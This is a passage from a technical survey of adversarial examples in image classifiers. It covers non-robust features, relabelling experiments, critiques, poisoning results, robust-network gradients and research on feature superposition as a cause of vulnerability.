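Activation patching tests what a network relies on by editing its activations. Researchers can also edit the training data and see what a new network learns. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues trained networks on adversarial examples whose labels looked wrong to a person. The networks still classified many ordinary photographs correctly, so the researchers concluded that adversarial perturbations contain patterns that help to classify unaltered images.

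### Robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With two classes labelled y = ±1, a feature is

useful if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

robustly useful if E[min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

A useful but non-robust feature meets the first condition, but its average correlation with the label turns negative under attack.

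For a linear feature with weights w, a max-norm attack lowers y · f(x) by ε‖w‖₁, so the feature is robust only if its usefulness exceeds that amount. Suppose a faint tint makes each of 784 pixels 0.02 brighter in one class and 0.02 darker in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.2. The sum of the pixels identifies the class 99.7% of the time, because the signal adds up to 15.7 while the summed noise has a standard deviation of 5.6. But changing every pixel by 0.05 can shift the sum by 39.2, which is enough to reverse the classification. If a thick stroke instead makes 100 pixels 0.4 brighter or darker, the signal is 40, and the same attack shifts the sum of those pixels by only 5.

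Ordinary training rewards both kinds of feature because both lower the loss on clean images. Adversarial training penalises reliance on the tint.

### The relabelling experiment

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train a standard network on the original images.
2. Choose a target class t for each training image and perturb the image towards t.
3. Replace the image's label with t.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these pairs alone, without adversarial training.
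5. Test it on clean, correctly labelled images.

The attack used 100 PGD steps under a Euclidean budget, so it was neither a single-step attack nor a sign attack. The budget was 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts part of ImageNet into nine broad groups of animals. The CIFAR-10 budget allows a root-mean-square change of about 2.3 brightness levels per component.

In the random-target version, each image gets a target drawn uniformly from all the classes. In the fixed-target version, every image moves to the next class in the list, so all cats become "deer" and all dogs become "frogs". These are the accuracies on clean test images:

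| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 networks also scored 55% (random) and 44% (fixed) on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, so the result does not depend on quirks of the original CIFAR-10 test set.

### From accuracy to features

The fixed-target version supports the stronger argument:

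1. The perturbation is too small to reverse robust features, so a perturbed cat labelled "deer" still has the robust features of a cat.
2. A network that learned from those features would call clean cats deer.
3. The new network instead classified 43.7% of clean images correctly, where guessing would give 10%.
4. It must therefore have learned patterns from the perturbations that also indicate the correct class in clean images.
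5. A small perturbation created these patterns, so a small perturbation can also reverse them, which makes them non-robust.
6. The same perturbations changed the original network's predictions, so that network responds to such patterns too.

A control supports the second premise. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment with perturbations made on an adversarially trained network, which should have few non-robust features to exploit. A new network trained on the resulting images assigned 5.8% of clean images to their correct class and 65.5% to the next class in the list. With perturbations from a standard network, the figures were 43.7% and 16.2%.

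The argument shows that useful non-robust features exist and that standard networks respond to them. It doesn't measure how much these features contribute to predictions on clean images, because an attack may exploit a feature that rarely determines the prediction there.

Ilyas and colleagues also use these features to explain transfer. If two networks learn the same fragile patterns from the same data, a perturbation that reverses those patterns will fool both. They trained five architectures on fixed-target examples made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from these examples were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples.

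### Leakage, mixed features and distillation

Robust features might also explain the random-target result. Random labels start out unrelated to an image's robust features, but perturbing an image towards "cat" can slightly strengthen its robust cat features, and a new network could learn from this faint correlation. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, tested this by training a linear classifier on ten features taken from a robust linear model. Its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 23.5% after random-target training, but only 6.8%, below chance, after fixed-target training.

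Goh compares the 23.5% with an accuracy of 88%, but the 88% is for Restricted ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 accuracy is 63.3%, and these ten features account for about a quarter of the part above chance. That is a lower bound, since non-linear robust features might account for more. Ilyas and colleagues obtained a similar 25.2% when they made random-target examples on a robust network. The fixed-target version avoids the problem because its robust features point towards the wrong label.

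*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) raises a different objection, to the definition of a useful non-robust feature. One of its constructions adds a robust signal that helps predict the class and a fragile signal that contains no information about it, and the sum still meets the definition. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) replies that such mixtures can't explain the fixed-target result, because the attack would reverse only the fragile part. The robust part would stay attached to the wrong label, and the new network would fail on clean images.

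The same exchange covers Eric Wallace's suggestion that the new network merely copies the old one through its labels, a process called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues answer that it can't be copying weights, because the experiment works across architectures. They say that copying features instead would be what they hypothesized, since copied features would help on clean images only if they were useful there. Their argument that the features are useful is persuasive, but it leaves open whether another network trained on the same data would have found them on its own.

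### Perturbations without usable features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fool one network but teach nothing useful to another. The attack lowers the target-class loss on network f while keeping the true-class loss low on ten other networks f_i:

minimise L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(f_i, x′, y)

Nakkiran compared this with ordinary PGD on CIFAR-10, using ten steps and fixed targets. The max-norm attacks took sign steps with a budget of 8/255, and the Euclidean attacks had a budget of 2.5, five times that of Ilyas and colleagues. The last two columns describe a new network trained on the relabelled examples:

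| Attack | Reaches target on f | Reaches target on a new network | Clean images given correct class | Clean images given next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, max norm | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, max norm | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, Euclidean | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, Euclidean | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

This refutes the claim that every adversarial example works by reversing useful features. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never made that claim. They add that the result strengthens the link between transfer and useful features, because the new network learned nothing useful from the perturbations that didn't transfer.

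Nakkiran's perturbations probably do contain features, though. The second term of the objective rewards evidence for the true class on ten networks, so the perturbation may strengthen the original class's features, both robust and non-robust. Training would then associate those features with the wrong label, making failure on clean images even more likely.

The sign-step row also weakens another part of the reply, where Engstrom and colleagues point out that their fixed-target network's predictions followed the non-robust association more often than the visible content, by 43.7% to 16.2%. In Nakkiran's replication with sign steps, the visible content led by 40.4% to 23.7%, though non-robust features still raised accuracy well above chance.

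Nakkiran also showed that a network can be fragile even when the data contain no fragile features. The task was to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A linear classifier can solve it robustly up to ε = 0.9. But when a ResNet-18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 such images, adversarial perturbations of ε = 0.01 changed its predictions on almost every test image. Stopping training after one epoch gave a robust network, so the fragility came from fitting the wrong labels.

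*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) divides adversarial examples into those that use non-robust features and "adversarial bugs", which exploit weaknesses in one particular set of weights.

### What the non-robust features might be

A fragile feature can still be meaningful to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features respond to small, highly predictive parts of robust ones, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An attack could alter such a part without changing the animal as a whole. If the proposal is right, robust and non-robust features overlap, and no dataset can separate them cleanly.

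*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful these features are. It argues that if they were as useful as natural image features, networks should be able to learn good representations from them alone. This is a stricter standard than accuracy on the classification task the original network learned them for.

An experiment in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) shows how much class information the perturbations can carry. It used 250-step PGD to perturb the images in each class towards another class, relabelled them to match, and then removed all the cat pictures. A network trained on the remaining images could still classify clean cats, although it had seen only other things perturbed towards "cat". But it failed on clean frogs, which it tended to classify as trucks. Removing the cats had removed every example labelled "frog", and the actual frog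 pictures were labelled "truck". The network had evidently learned from the visible content as well as from the perturbations.

The relabelling result also implies a way to sabotage training. As Nakkiran points out, an attacker can leave every label correct but perturb each image towards another class. The network then learns to associate that other class's patterns with the wrong label. In the 2021 study, networks of five architectures trained on such images scored 6% to 11% on clean images.

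### Why a network can learn from perturbations

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, gave the first mathematical account. They studied two-class networks with one hidden layer, trained on images that are nearly orthogonal to one another. Such a network has a linear decision boundary, whose weight vector is a sum of the training images:

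w = Σ_n λ_n y_n x_n, with every λ_n positive

A Euclidean step towards a new label t is therefore δ = εt · w/‖w‖. Each perturbation contains a small amount of every training example, added for one class and subtracted for the other.

Now train a second network on the pairs (x_n + δ_n, t_n). If all its coefficients are equal, its weight vector is proportional to

Σ_n t_n(x_n + δ_n) = Σ_n t_n x_n + Nε · w/‖w‖

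because t_n² = 1. With random labels, the images in the first sum mostly cancel, and its length grows only as √N. The perturbations all contribute in the same direction, so their sum grows as N. This is the same reason that a gradient step beats random noise across many pixels, applied here to many images.

Kumano and colleagues also added perturbations to pure noise, so the images had no natural content. Networks trained on this perturbed noise reached 27.9% accuracy on clean MNIST digits and 30.2% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, but only 10.2% on CIFAR-10, which is chance level. Their results on natural images varied greatly between datasets. With max-norm perturbations and fixed targets, accuracy was 51.5% on CIFAR-10, more than twice Nakkiran's figure, but 10.3% on MNIST.

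The theory explains less about the fixed-target result, which is the more important one. If every label flips, the first sum no longer cancels and instead points in the wrong direction. To handle that case, Kumano and colleagues had to assume that standard classifiers focus on non-robust features, which is part of what the experiment was meant to show. They also say that their account does not address whether the features in a perturbation are robust. Superposition offers a different account of why perturbations carry class information.

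*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) drops the orthogonality condition but requires very wide networks. The perturbation is again a weighted sum of training images, plus a remainder that matters less in higher dimensions. The second network provably agrees with the first on inputs far enough from both decision boundaries, provided the main terms of the two networks also agree. These shallow networks can only capture raw pixel patterns, so the proof doesn't cover the higher-level features of deep networks.

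### Would single-step examples work?

The proof for wide networks assumes a single gradient step, which makes it the closest evidence on single-step relabelling. That step has a fixed Euclidean length and keeps the relative sizes of the gradient's components, whereas FGSM keeps only their signs. In the linear case, if the components of w follow a normal distribution, the cosine between w and its sign pattern is about 0.80, so a second network would still learn a similar direction.

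One step is less reliable on a deep network. It often fails to change the source network's prediction to the chosen class, and the new label would then not match that prediction. Single-step examples transfer relatively well, and the experiments above link transfer to learnability, but those transfer rates counted any error, while relabelling needs features of one particular class. Ilyas and colleagues, Nakkiran and the poisoning study all used at least ten steps, so their experiments don't show whether a deep network would learn as much from FGSM examples.

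Label leaking would at least not inflate accuracy on clean test images. A new network might learn to predict the target label from the regular pattern that a single gradient-sign step leaves in its training images, but clean images don't contain that pattern.

### Weights and gradients of robust networks

Another way to study learned features is to compare a standard network with an adversarially trained one of the same architecture. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed in 2014 that adversarial training made the first-layer weights of their maxout network more localised, so that each unit responded to a smaller part of the digit. They trained with FGSM, so the effect occurs with single-step training, though the evidence is a visual comparison of the weights.

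The reason may be that the ε‖w‖₁ term in the logistic regression formula pushes every weight towards zero equally, so a weight stays nonzero only if its pixel provides enough evidence about the class. Weights on the uninformative background should reach zero first.

Tsipras and colleagues observed, as Ilyas and colleagues report, that the input gradients of robust networks look more meaningful to people, with outlines that resemble the object, whereas those of standard networks look like noise. The robust networks in that comparison had trained on multi-step PGD examples.

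Ilyas and colleagues reproduced the effect in a model with two bell-shaped clouds of points, centred on μ and −μ. The standard classifier's gradient points along Σ⁻¹μ, where Σ is the covariance of each cloud. It favours directions with little variance, even if the class means hardly differ there. Robust training against Euclidean perturbations replaces Σ with

Σ_r = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √((1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ²)

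where λ falls as the budget grows. The added variance has the greatest effect on directions that had little to begin with.

For example, let μ = (1, 0.1), with variances of 1 and 0.01. The standard gradient is (1, 10), which points almost entirely along the second coordinate and has a cosine of 0.20 with μ. With λ = 4, the robust gradient is about (0.69, 0.33), and the cosine rises to 0.94. For images, μ would be half the difference between the two classes' average images, so a gradient along μ could look like an object.

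Single-step training probably has a similar effect while it remains stable, because the networks it then produces resist multi-step attacks. In catastrophic overfitting, gradients lose their alignment, and a recognisable outline would probably disappear.

### Recovering images from representations

The attack by Sabour and colleagues gave one image almost the same representation as another without visibly changing it. Ilyas and colleagues posed the same problem without a perturbation budget. They started from an unrelated image or from noise and adjusted the pixels to solve

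minimise ‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂

where g is the penultimate layer. When they started from noise, the images recovered from a robust network resembled the originals, while those from a standard network did not. A separate 2019 paper led by Engstrom, *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, takes up this property of robust networks.

Ilyas and colleagues then used the recovered images, with their correct labels, as training sets for ordinary training. The last two columns give accuracy under Euclidean attacks on CIFAR-10:

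| Training | Clean | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, recovered from robust network, starting from images | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, recovered from robust network, starting from noise | 84.1% | 48.3% | 29.4% |
| Ordinary, recovered from standard network, starting from images | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
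| Ordinary, recovered from standard network, starting from noise | 45.6% | 1.5% | 0.0% |

New networks trained on images recovered from the robust network therefore gained part of its robustness, even though they never trained on adversarial examples. Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation, because accuracy levelled off at 48.3% under attacks of up to 2,500 steps. The training data clearly influence which features a network learns.

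The robust source network was trained on seven-step PGD examples with a Euclidean budget of 0.5. These results don't show whether single-step training would have the same outcome, and robustness to FGSM alone would be a poor reason to expect it. A network can resist FGSM only by masking its gradients, in which case small pixel changes can still change its representation a lot, and images with matching representations may not look alike.

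A standard network can also have some robust layers, so its robust accuracy doesn't show how stable each layer is. Engstrom and colleagues measured how far a small perturbation can move a layer's output, relative to the average distance between images. By this measure, the first few layers of two older standard networks, VGG and AlexNet, were almost as robust as those of an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

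### Features shared between classes

Robust networks also differ from standard ones in how much their classes share. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, published in June 2025, tracks features that support more than one class, such as wheels for cars and trucks. For an image of class i, it multiplies each penultimate activation by its weight for that class:

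A_i(x) = (h₁W_i1, h₂W_i2, …, h_nW_in)

The entries of A_i(x) add up to the class's logit, apart from any bias. The study averages these vectors over the adversarial examples of each class and calculates the cosine between the averages for every pair of classes. The sum of the positive cosines is a score for sharing and can range from 0 to 90 for ten classes.

During multi-step PGD training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, sharing first rose and then fell:

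| Checkpoint | Sharing score | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7 | 36.9% |
| Best | 25.6 | 47.8% |
| Last | 9.0 | 42.5% |

The late fall in accuracy is robust overfitting, a gradual loss of robustness on test images while robustness on training images keeps improving. The proposed explanation is that the network stops using features that classes share. Wheels, for example, help to separate cars from frogs but also raise the score for "truck". Once the training loss is low, the network can reduce it further by ignoring wheels and relying on details found only in cars. It then lacks evidence that would have helped it classify new images.

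Two findings support this account. At a budget of 2/255, where robust overfitting is mild, sharing hardly fell. It also stayed high when the network trained on another network's soft labels, which can give "truck" some probability for a picture of a car. Neither finding shows that losing shared features causes the overfitting, since memorising the training images could cause both the loss and the overfitting.

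Sharing also increased in single-step training up to the best checkpoint. It then fell much more abruptly, with the score reaching 2.1 after catastrophic overfitting. Standard networks scored well below robust ones and changed little late in training, but the study measured them on clean images, so their scores are not directly comparable.

The result also depends on how one measures sharing. Comparing all pairs of individual images, rather than class averages, gave cosines near zero throughout training. But when each image was compared only with the most similar one from the other class, sharing again fell between the best and last checkpoints.

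## Interference between features that share dimensions

A layer with two units can hold only two directions at right angles to each other. If a network stores three features there, some of their directions must overlap, and a readout of one feature then picks up part of another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls storing more features than dimensions superposition, and it calls the unwanted part of the readout interference. The paper studied both in very small networks trained on artificial data with known features, and found early evidence that attackers can exploit interference.

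### Three features in two dimensions

In the toy model, each component of the input x is the strength of one feature. The network compresses x into a smaller hidden vector h and then tries to recover it:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column w_i of W is the direction that stores feature i. When every feature was active most of the time, the trained networks stored only as many features as they had hidden units. When features were sparse, meaning usually zero, networks with the ReLU stored more features than they had hidden units, but networks without it never did.

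For three equally important and equally sparse features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Each pair of directions has a dot product of −0.5, so before the bias and ReLU the readout of feature 1 is

w₁ · h = x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃

If only feature 2 is active, this readout is negative and ReLU sets it to zero, so the interference does no harm. But an attacker who raises x₁ by 0.1 and lowers x₂ and x₃ by 0.1 raises the readout by 0.2, twice as much as if the directions were orthogonal.

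With more features, each overlap can be smaller, but there are more of them to add. Suppose a network spreads 100 directions of length 1 evenly through 50 dimensions. The squared overlaps between one direction and the other 99 sum to 1, so a typical overlap is about 0.1. If every overlap is that size, a max-norm perturbation of size ε can change the readout by ε(1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 11ε, compared with ε for orthogonal directions. Under a Euclidean budget, the overlaps increase the possible change by a factor of only √2, or about 1.4. Interference should therefore help a gradient-sign attack more than a Euclidean one.

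A negative bias protects the network against ordinary interference. With a bias of −0.2, one other feature at full strength adds 0.1 to the readout, and ReLU removes it. But if half the overlaps are positive, raising those about 50 features by 0.05 each adds 0.25, which exceeds the bias.

Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy models with perturbations up to 10% of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They calculated the attacks directly from WᵀW because gradient masking made gradient descent work poorly on very sparse inputs, where ReLU outputs were zero 99% of the time.

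"Toy Models of Superposition" makes no firm claim about how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice. In its toy model, the attacker can change each feature directly, whereas someone attacking an image classifier can only change pixels.

### The best attack on a linear bottleneck

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (ICML 2026), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues worked out which perturbations exploit the overlaps between a classifier's features. Their artificial task has K classes, each with its own group of input components that take values between 0 and 1. The correct class is the one whose group has the largest sum, so the true class of a perturbed input is easy to recompute, which isn't possible with photographs.

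The network is linear, with a bottleneck of m dimensions:

h = W_e x

z = W_d h

When m is smaller than K, the class directions cannot all be orthogonal. Write w_c for the row of W_d that computes the score of class c. To move an input from class j to class k, an attacker has to raise the margin z_k − z_j. A perturbation δ changes it by

(w_k − w_j) · W_e δ = g · δ, where g = W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

Under a Euclidean budget, this product is largest when δ points in the same direction as g:

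δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂

Under a max-norm budget, the argument used to derive FGSM applies to each component separately and gives

δ = ε · sign(W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j))

The gradient-sign step ε sign(g), where g is the input gradient of the class margin z_k − z_j, raises that margin by ε‖g‖₁. FGSM on the cross-entropy loss takes the same step if k is the only wrong class with a noticeable probability.

One of their three-class examples shows how interference creates an adversarial example. Each class has one input component, and the encoder and decoder use the same directions:

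w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (0, 1), w₃ = (0.71, −0.71)

The margin of class 1 over class 2 is then x₁ − x₂ + 1.41x₃. The largest weight is on x₃, even though x₃ doesn't affect which of the two classes has more evidence. The network correctly assigns the input (0.3, 0.5, 0.1) to class 2 with a margin of 0.06. A sign step of 0.05 towards class 1 changes the input to (0.35, 0.45, 0.15). The network now predicts class 1 by a margin of 0.11, although class 2 still has the most evidence. With orthogonal directions, the margin would be x₁ − x₂, and the two classes would tie only after a step of 0.1, which also makes their evidence equal.

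If the third direction is (0.71, 0.71) instead, x₃ does not affect the margin between classes 1 and 2. Stevinson and colleagues use this comparison to show that the arrangement of the directions matters as well as their number.

When a network stores three classes in two dimensions as an equilateral triangle, the margin between any two classes is 1.5(x_i − x_j). The network therefore always picks the class with the most evidence, and no adversarial example exists. So superposition is sufficient for vulnerability in some arrangements, but not in all.

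### Attacks found by search

Stevinson and colleagues compared the predicted Euclidean perturbations with those that PGD found in up to 50 steps. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a similarity of about zero. Adding a ReLU and biases to the decoder hardly changed the results.

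High similarity is weak evidence for the role of superposition, because PGD follows gradients and the formula gives the gradient of the margin in any linear network, including one with orthogonal class directions. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) also points out that the formula alone doesn't show that superposition causes vulnerability.

Varying the amount of compression is a better test. This is the robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2:

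| Bottleneck | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Robustness fell sharply as more classes shared the same number of dimensions. Without compression, the class directions became orthogonal, and none of 1,000 attempts changed the prediction without also changing the true class. The accuracies for one class per dimension are still below 100%, possibly because they count errors on clean inputs or cases where the true class changed.

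An independent replication in 2026 used longer training and a stronger attack. Robust accuracy again fell with every increase in compression. The wider bottleneck was more robust at two, three and four classes per dimension in the original results, but in the replication it was less robust at two, about equal at three and clearly more robust only at four. The apparent benefit of extra capacity is therefore less certain.

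Another experiment kept one class direction orthogonal to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes left that class's inputs unchanged. This result links the attacks to overlaps between particular directions, which the total amount of compression can't do.

### Shared geometry and transfer

The same formula gives a geometric explanation of transfer. Suppose a second network has the same encoder and class directions as the first, but rotated by an orthogonal matrix Q. Its attack direction is

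(QW_e)ᵀ(Qw_k − Qw_j) = W_eᵀQᵀQ(w_k − w_j) = W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

The rotation cancels because QᵀQ is the identity. Two networks can therefore have different activations and still be vulnerable to the same perturbation, as long as their feature directions have the same lengths and the same angles between them.

Stevinson and colleagues tested whether networks with more similar geometry are also more vulnerable to each other's attacks. They changed the correlations between inputs, because features that are often active together tend to take up positions where they interfere less. For each kind of data, they trained ten networks and compared all 45 pairs:

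| Evidence in the training data | Similarity of geometry (6 classes, 2 dimensions) | Attacks that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent between classes | 0.18 | 5% |
| Correlated within pairs of classes | 0.47 | 33% |
| Correlated around a ring of all classes | 0.92 | 98% |

Each network has a table of cosines between its class directions, and the similarity score is the correlation between the two networks' tables. Stronger correlations in the data left fewer good arrangements, so networks with different random starting weights ended up more alike.

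The three conditions differ in their data as well as their geometry, so the experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of geometry. A stricter test would compare pairs of networks trained on the same data, where some pairs arrange their features similarly and others don't.

Image classifiers also learn similar arrangements. For CIFAR-10, the cosines between class directions had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.99 across random seeds, and similar classes such as cats and dogs lay closer together. This could help explain why transferred examples often make models confuse similar classes.

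Networks fine-tuned from a model pre-trained on ImageNet classified CIFAR-10 almost perfectly. Their class directions were about equally spaced, but in a different order for each seed. If shared class geometry is the main cause of transfer, attacks should transfer poorly between these networks.

### Vision transformers with a bottleneck

To test the account on images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and exchange information between them. They inserted a linear bottleneck just before the class scores. For each successful attack from class s to class t, they compared two quantities for every class c:

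a_c = ∇ₓz_c · δ

r_c = w_c · (w_t − w_s)

The first quantity estimates, to first order, how much the perturbation changes the score of class c. The second depends only on the overlaps between the class directions. The correlation excludes classes s and t because any attack from s to t must raise t's score relative to s's, so including them would have inflated the result.

The correlations and accuracies for CIFAR-10 were as follows, with a max-norm PGD attack and a budget of 2/255:

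| Bottleneck width | Correlation between a and r | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

In the narrowest network, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps. The effect also occurs in accurate networks. ResNet-50 classifiers with at least 94.5% clean accuracy showed the same trend, with the correlation falling from 0.80 to 0.33.

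Part of this trend comes from the number of dimensions alone. To first order, a_c equals w_c · u, where u is the shift the perturbation causes in the bottleneck. If the class directions are evenly spread, the correlation mainly reflects how closely u aligns with w_t − w_s. In a plane, a random direction less than 90° away from w_t − w_s has an average cosine of 0.64 with it, compared with 0.26 in ten dimensions. The narrowest network should therefore show a fair amount of correlation even under an attack that makes no special use of the overlaps.

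The accuracies are a bigger problem for a strong version of the claim. Widening the bottleneck from 2 to 10 dimensions cut the average overlap from 0.61 to 0.12, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points. Under attack, the widest network kept 15% of its clean accuracy, slightly less than the 20% the narrowest kept.

Stevinson and colleagues use these accuracies to argue that vulnerability doesn't simply reflect low capacity, since accuracy on blurred or noisy images rose along with clean accuracy. But most of the vulnerability remained when the overlaps between class directions were small. The remaining vulnerability could come from superposition in earlier layers, which the experiment didn't measure, or from something else. Stevinson and colleagues say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but hasn't been shown to be necessary.

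Weight decay can also create a bottleneck that was not built into the network. When it was strengthened, the number of dimensions that explained 95% of the variation in the representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between a and r rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues warn that ordinary regularisation may create vulnerability. However, the correlation measures how well overlaps predict the form of an attack, not how easily the attack succeeds.

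### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) make the stronger claim that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Their toy models had 100 features and 20 hidden units. They varied superposition by changing how often each feature was active, from always to 10% of the time. The attack added a little noise and then took a single gradient step whose Euclidean length was 10% of the average input's.

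Networks with more features per dimension were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped when the features formed antipodal pairs, in which two features share one dimension and point in opposite directions. Changing how often features are active also changes the test data, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the trend rather than create it, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLU units active for the attack to use.

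Gorton and Lewis also tested whether adversarial training changes superposition. Training on equal parts clean and perturbed inputs lowered the number of features per dimension, even when the data were equally sparse. In one comparison, the average overlap was about twice as large in the ordinary network as in the robust one. But the robust networks were often harder to attack than their level of superposition predicted. They suspect that some arrangements of the same number of features are less vulnerable than others.

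Adversarial training doesn't easily remove superposition altogether. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues needed perturbations 80% as long as the input to do so.

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network abandon non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and needs less superposition. The abandoned features had interfered more with others on average, while the remaining ones tended to form antipodal pairs. This fits the dip that Gorton and Lewis found. The study also tested the explanation on artificial data in which the robust features were chosen in advance.

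### Counting active features in a ResNet

Nobody can read the features of an ordinary image classifier directly from its weights, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations h from a few items in a large dictionary of directions d_i:

s = ReLU(W_enc h + b)

ĥ = Σ_i s_i d_i

Training penalises the reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖² and limits how many entries of s are active, either by penalising their size or by keeping only the largest. The dictionary has more directions than the layer has units, so the SAE can represent features in superposition. Each s_i estimates how strongly one feature is present, but the training objective doesn't guarantee that the network itself uses that feature.

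Gorton and Lewis trained SAEs on ResNet18 ImageNet classifiers that had received different amounts of adversarial training. With the same number of active entries, the SAEs reconstructed the more robust networks more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no hypothesis for another cause. However, robust networks' activations may vary along fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct even if the features overlapped just as much. Shi and colleagues also note that the study did not test such alternative causes.

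The SAEs also allowed Gorton and Lewis to compare clean images with their perturbed counterparts. These are the average numbers of active features over 100,000 images per condition:

| Layer | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| Stage 1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
| Stage 2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| Stage 3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

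The single-step attack activated 28% more features than clean images did at the first layer, but only 2% more at the last. The multi-step attack activated 179% more at the last layer. Gorton and Lewis suggest that repeated steps make better use of interference deep in the network.

In a correction notice dated 15 September 2025, Gorton and Lewis report fixing a plotting bug that had exaggerated the difference between clean and adversarial images in the chart of these counts. Their text still describes the FGSM increase as similar across the first three stages, although the counts show it shrinking from 29% to 3%.

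These counts are the most direct evidence on how gradient-sign examples affect features in superposition, since the other experiments mostly used Euclidean or multi-step attacks. They give little support to the idea that a single step causes errors by activating many extra features near the output. The step could still cause errors through interference by changing the strengths of features that are already active, which the counts don't measure.

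A higher count under PGD could occur without interference, because an SAE trained on ordinary images may need more dictionary entries to reconstruct any unfamiliar activation. The count also doesn't show which of the extra features, if any, changed the prediction.

Stevinson and colleagues tested whether SAE reconstructions at least preserve an attack. In CLIP, a larger model trained on images and text, they replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction. In three earlier layers, the replacement restored the correct answer for at most 2% of attacked images. In the last layer, it restored 11%, but also lowered accuracy on clean images from 100% to 86%. The reconstructions therefore contain most of what makes the attack work, although the test doesn't identify the features responsible.

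### A measure that points the other way

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used SAEs to test whether adversarial training always reduces superposition. They calculated each feature's share p_i of the total SAE activation and converted the shares into an effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σ_i p_i log p_i)

Four equally active features give F = 4. If one feature has 97% of the activation and three others have 1% each, F is only 1.18. Dividing F by the number of units in the layer gives the measure of superposition.

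Multi-step adversarial training raised the effective number of features in some cases and lowered it in others. The number rose to as much as twice its original value with two classes, but could fall by up to 60% with ten. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the deep ones. Wider networks were more likely to gain features, while narrow ones were more likely to lose them.

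Bereska and colleagues conclude that networks with spare capacity add features as a defense, while networks without it drop some. This contradicts the prediction that robustness always requires less superposition. But neither F nor the reconstruction error used by Gorton and Lewis measures the overlaps between features. A network could store more features and still be more robust if they were arranged so that fewer overlaps affected the class scores, as in the triangle.

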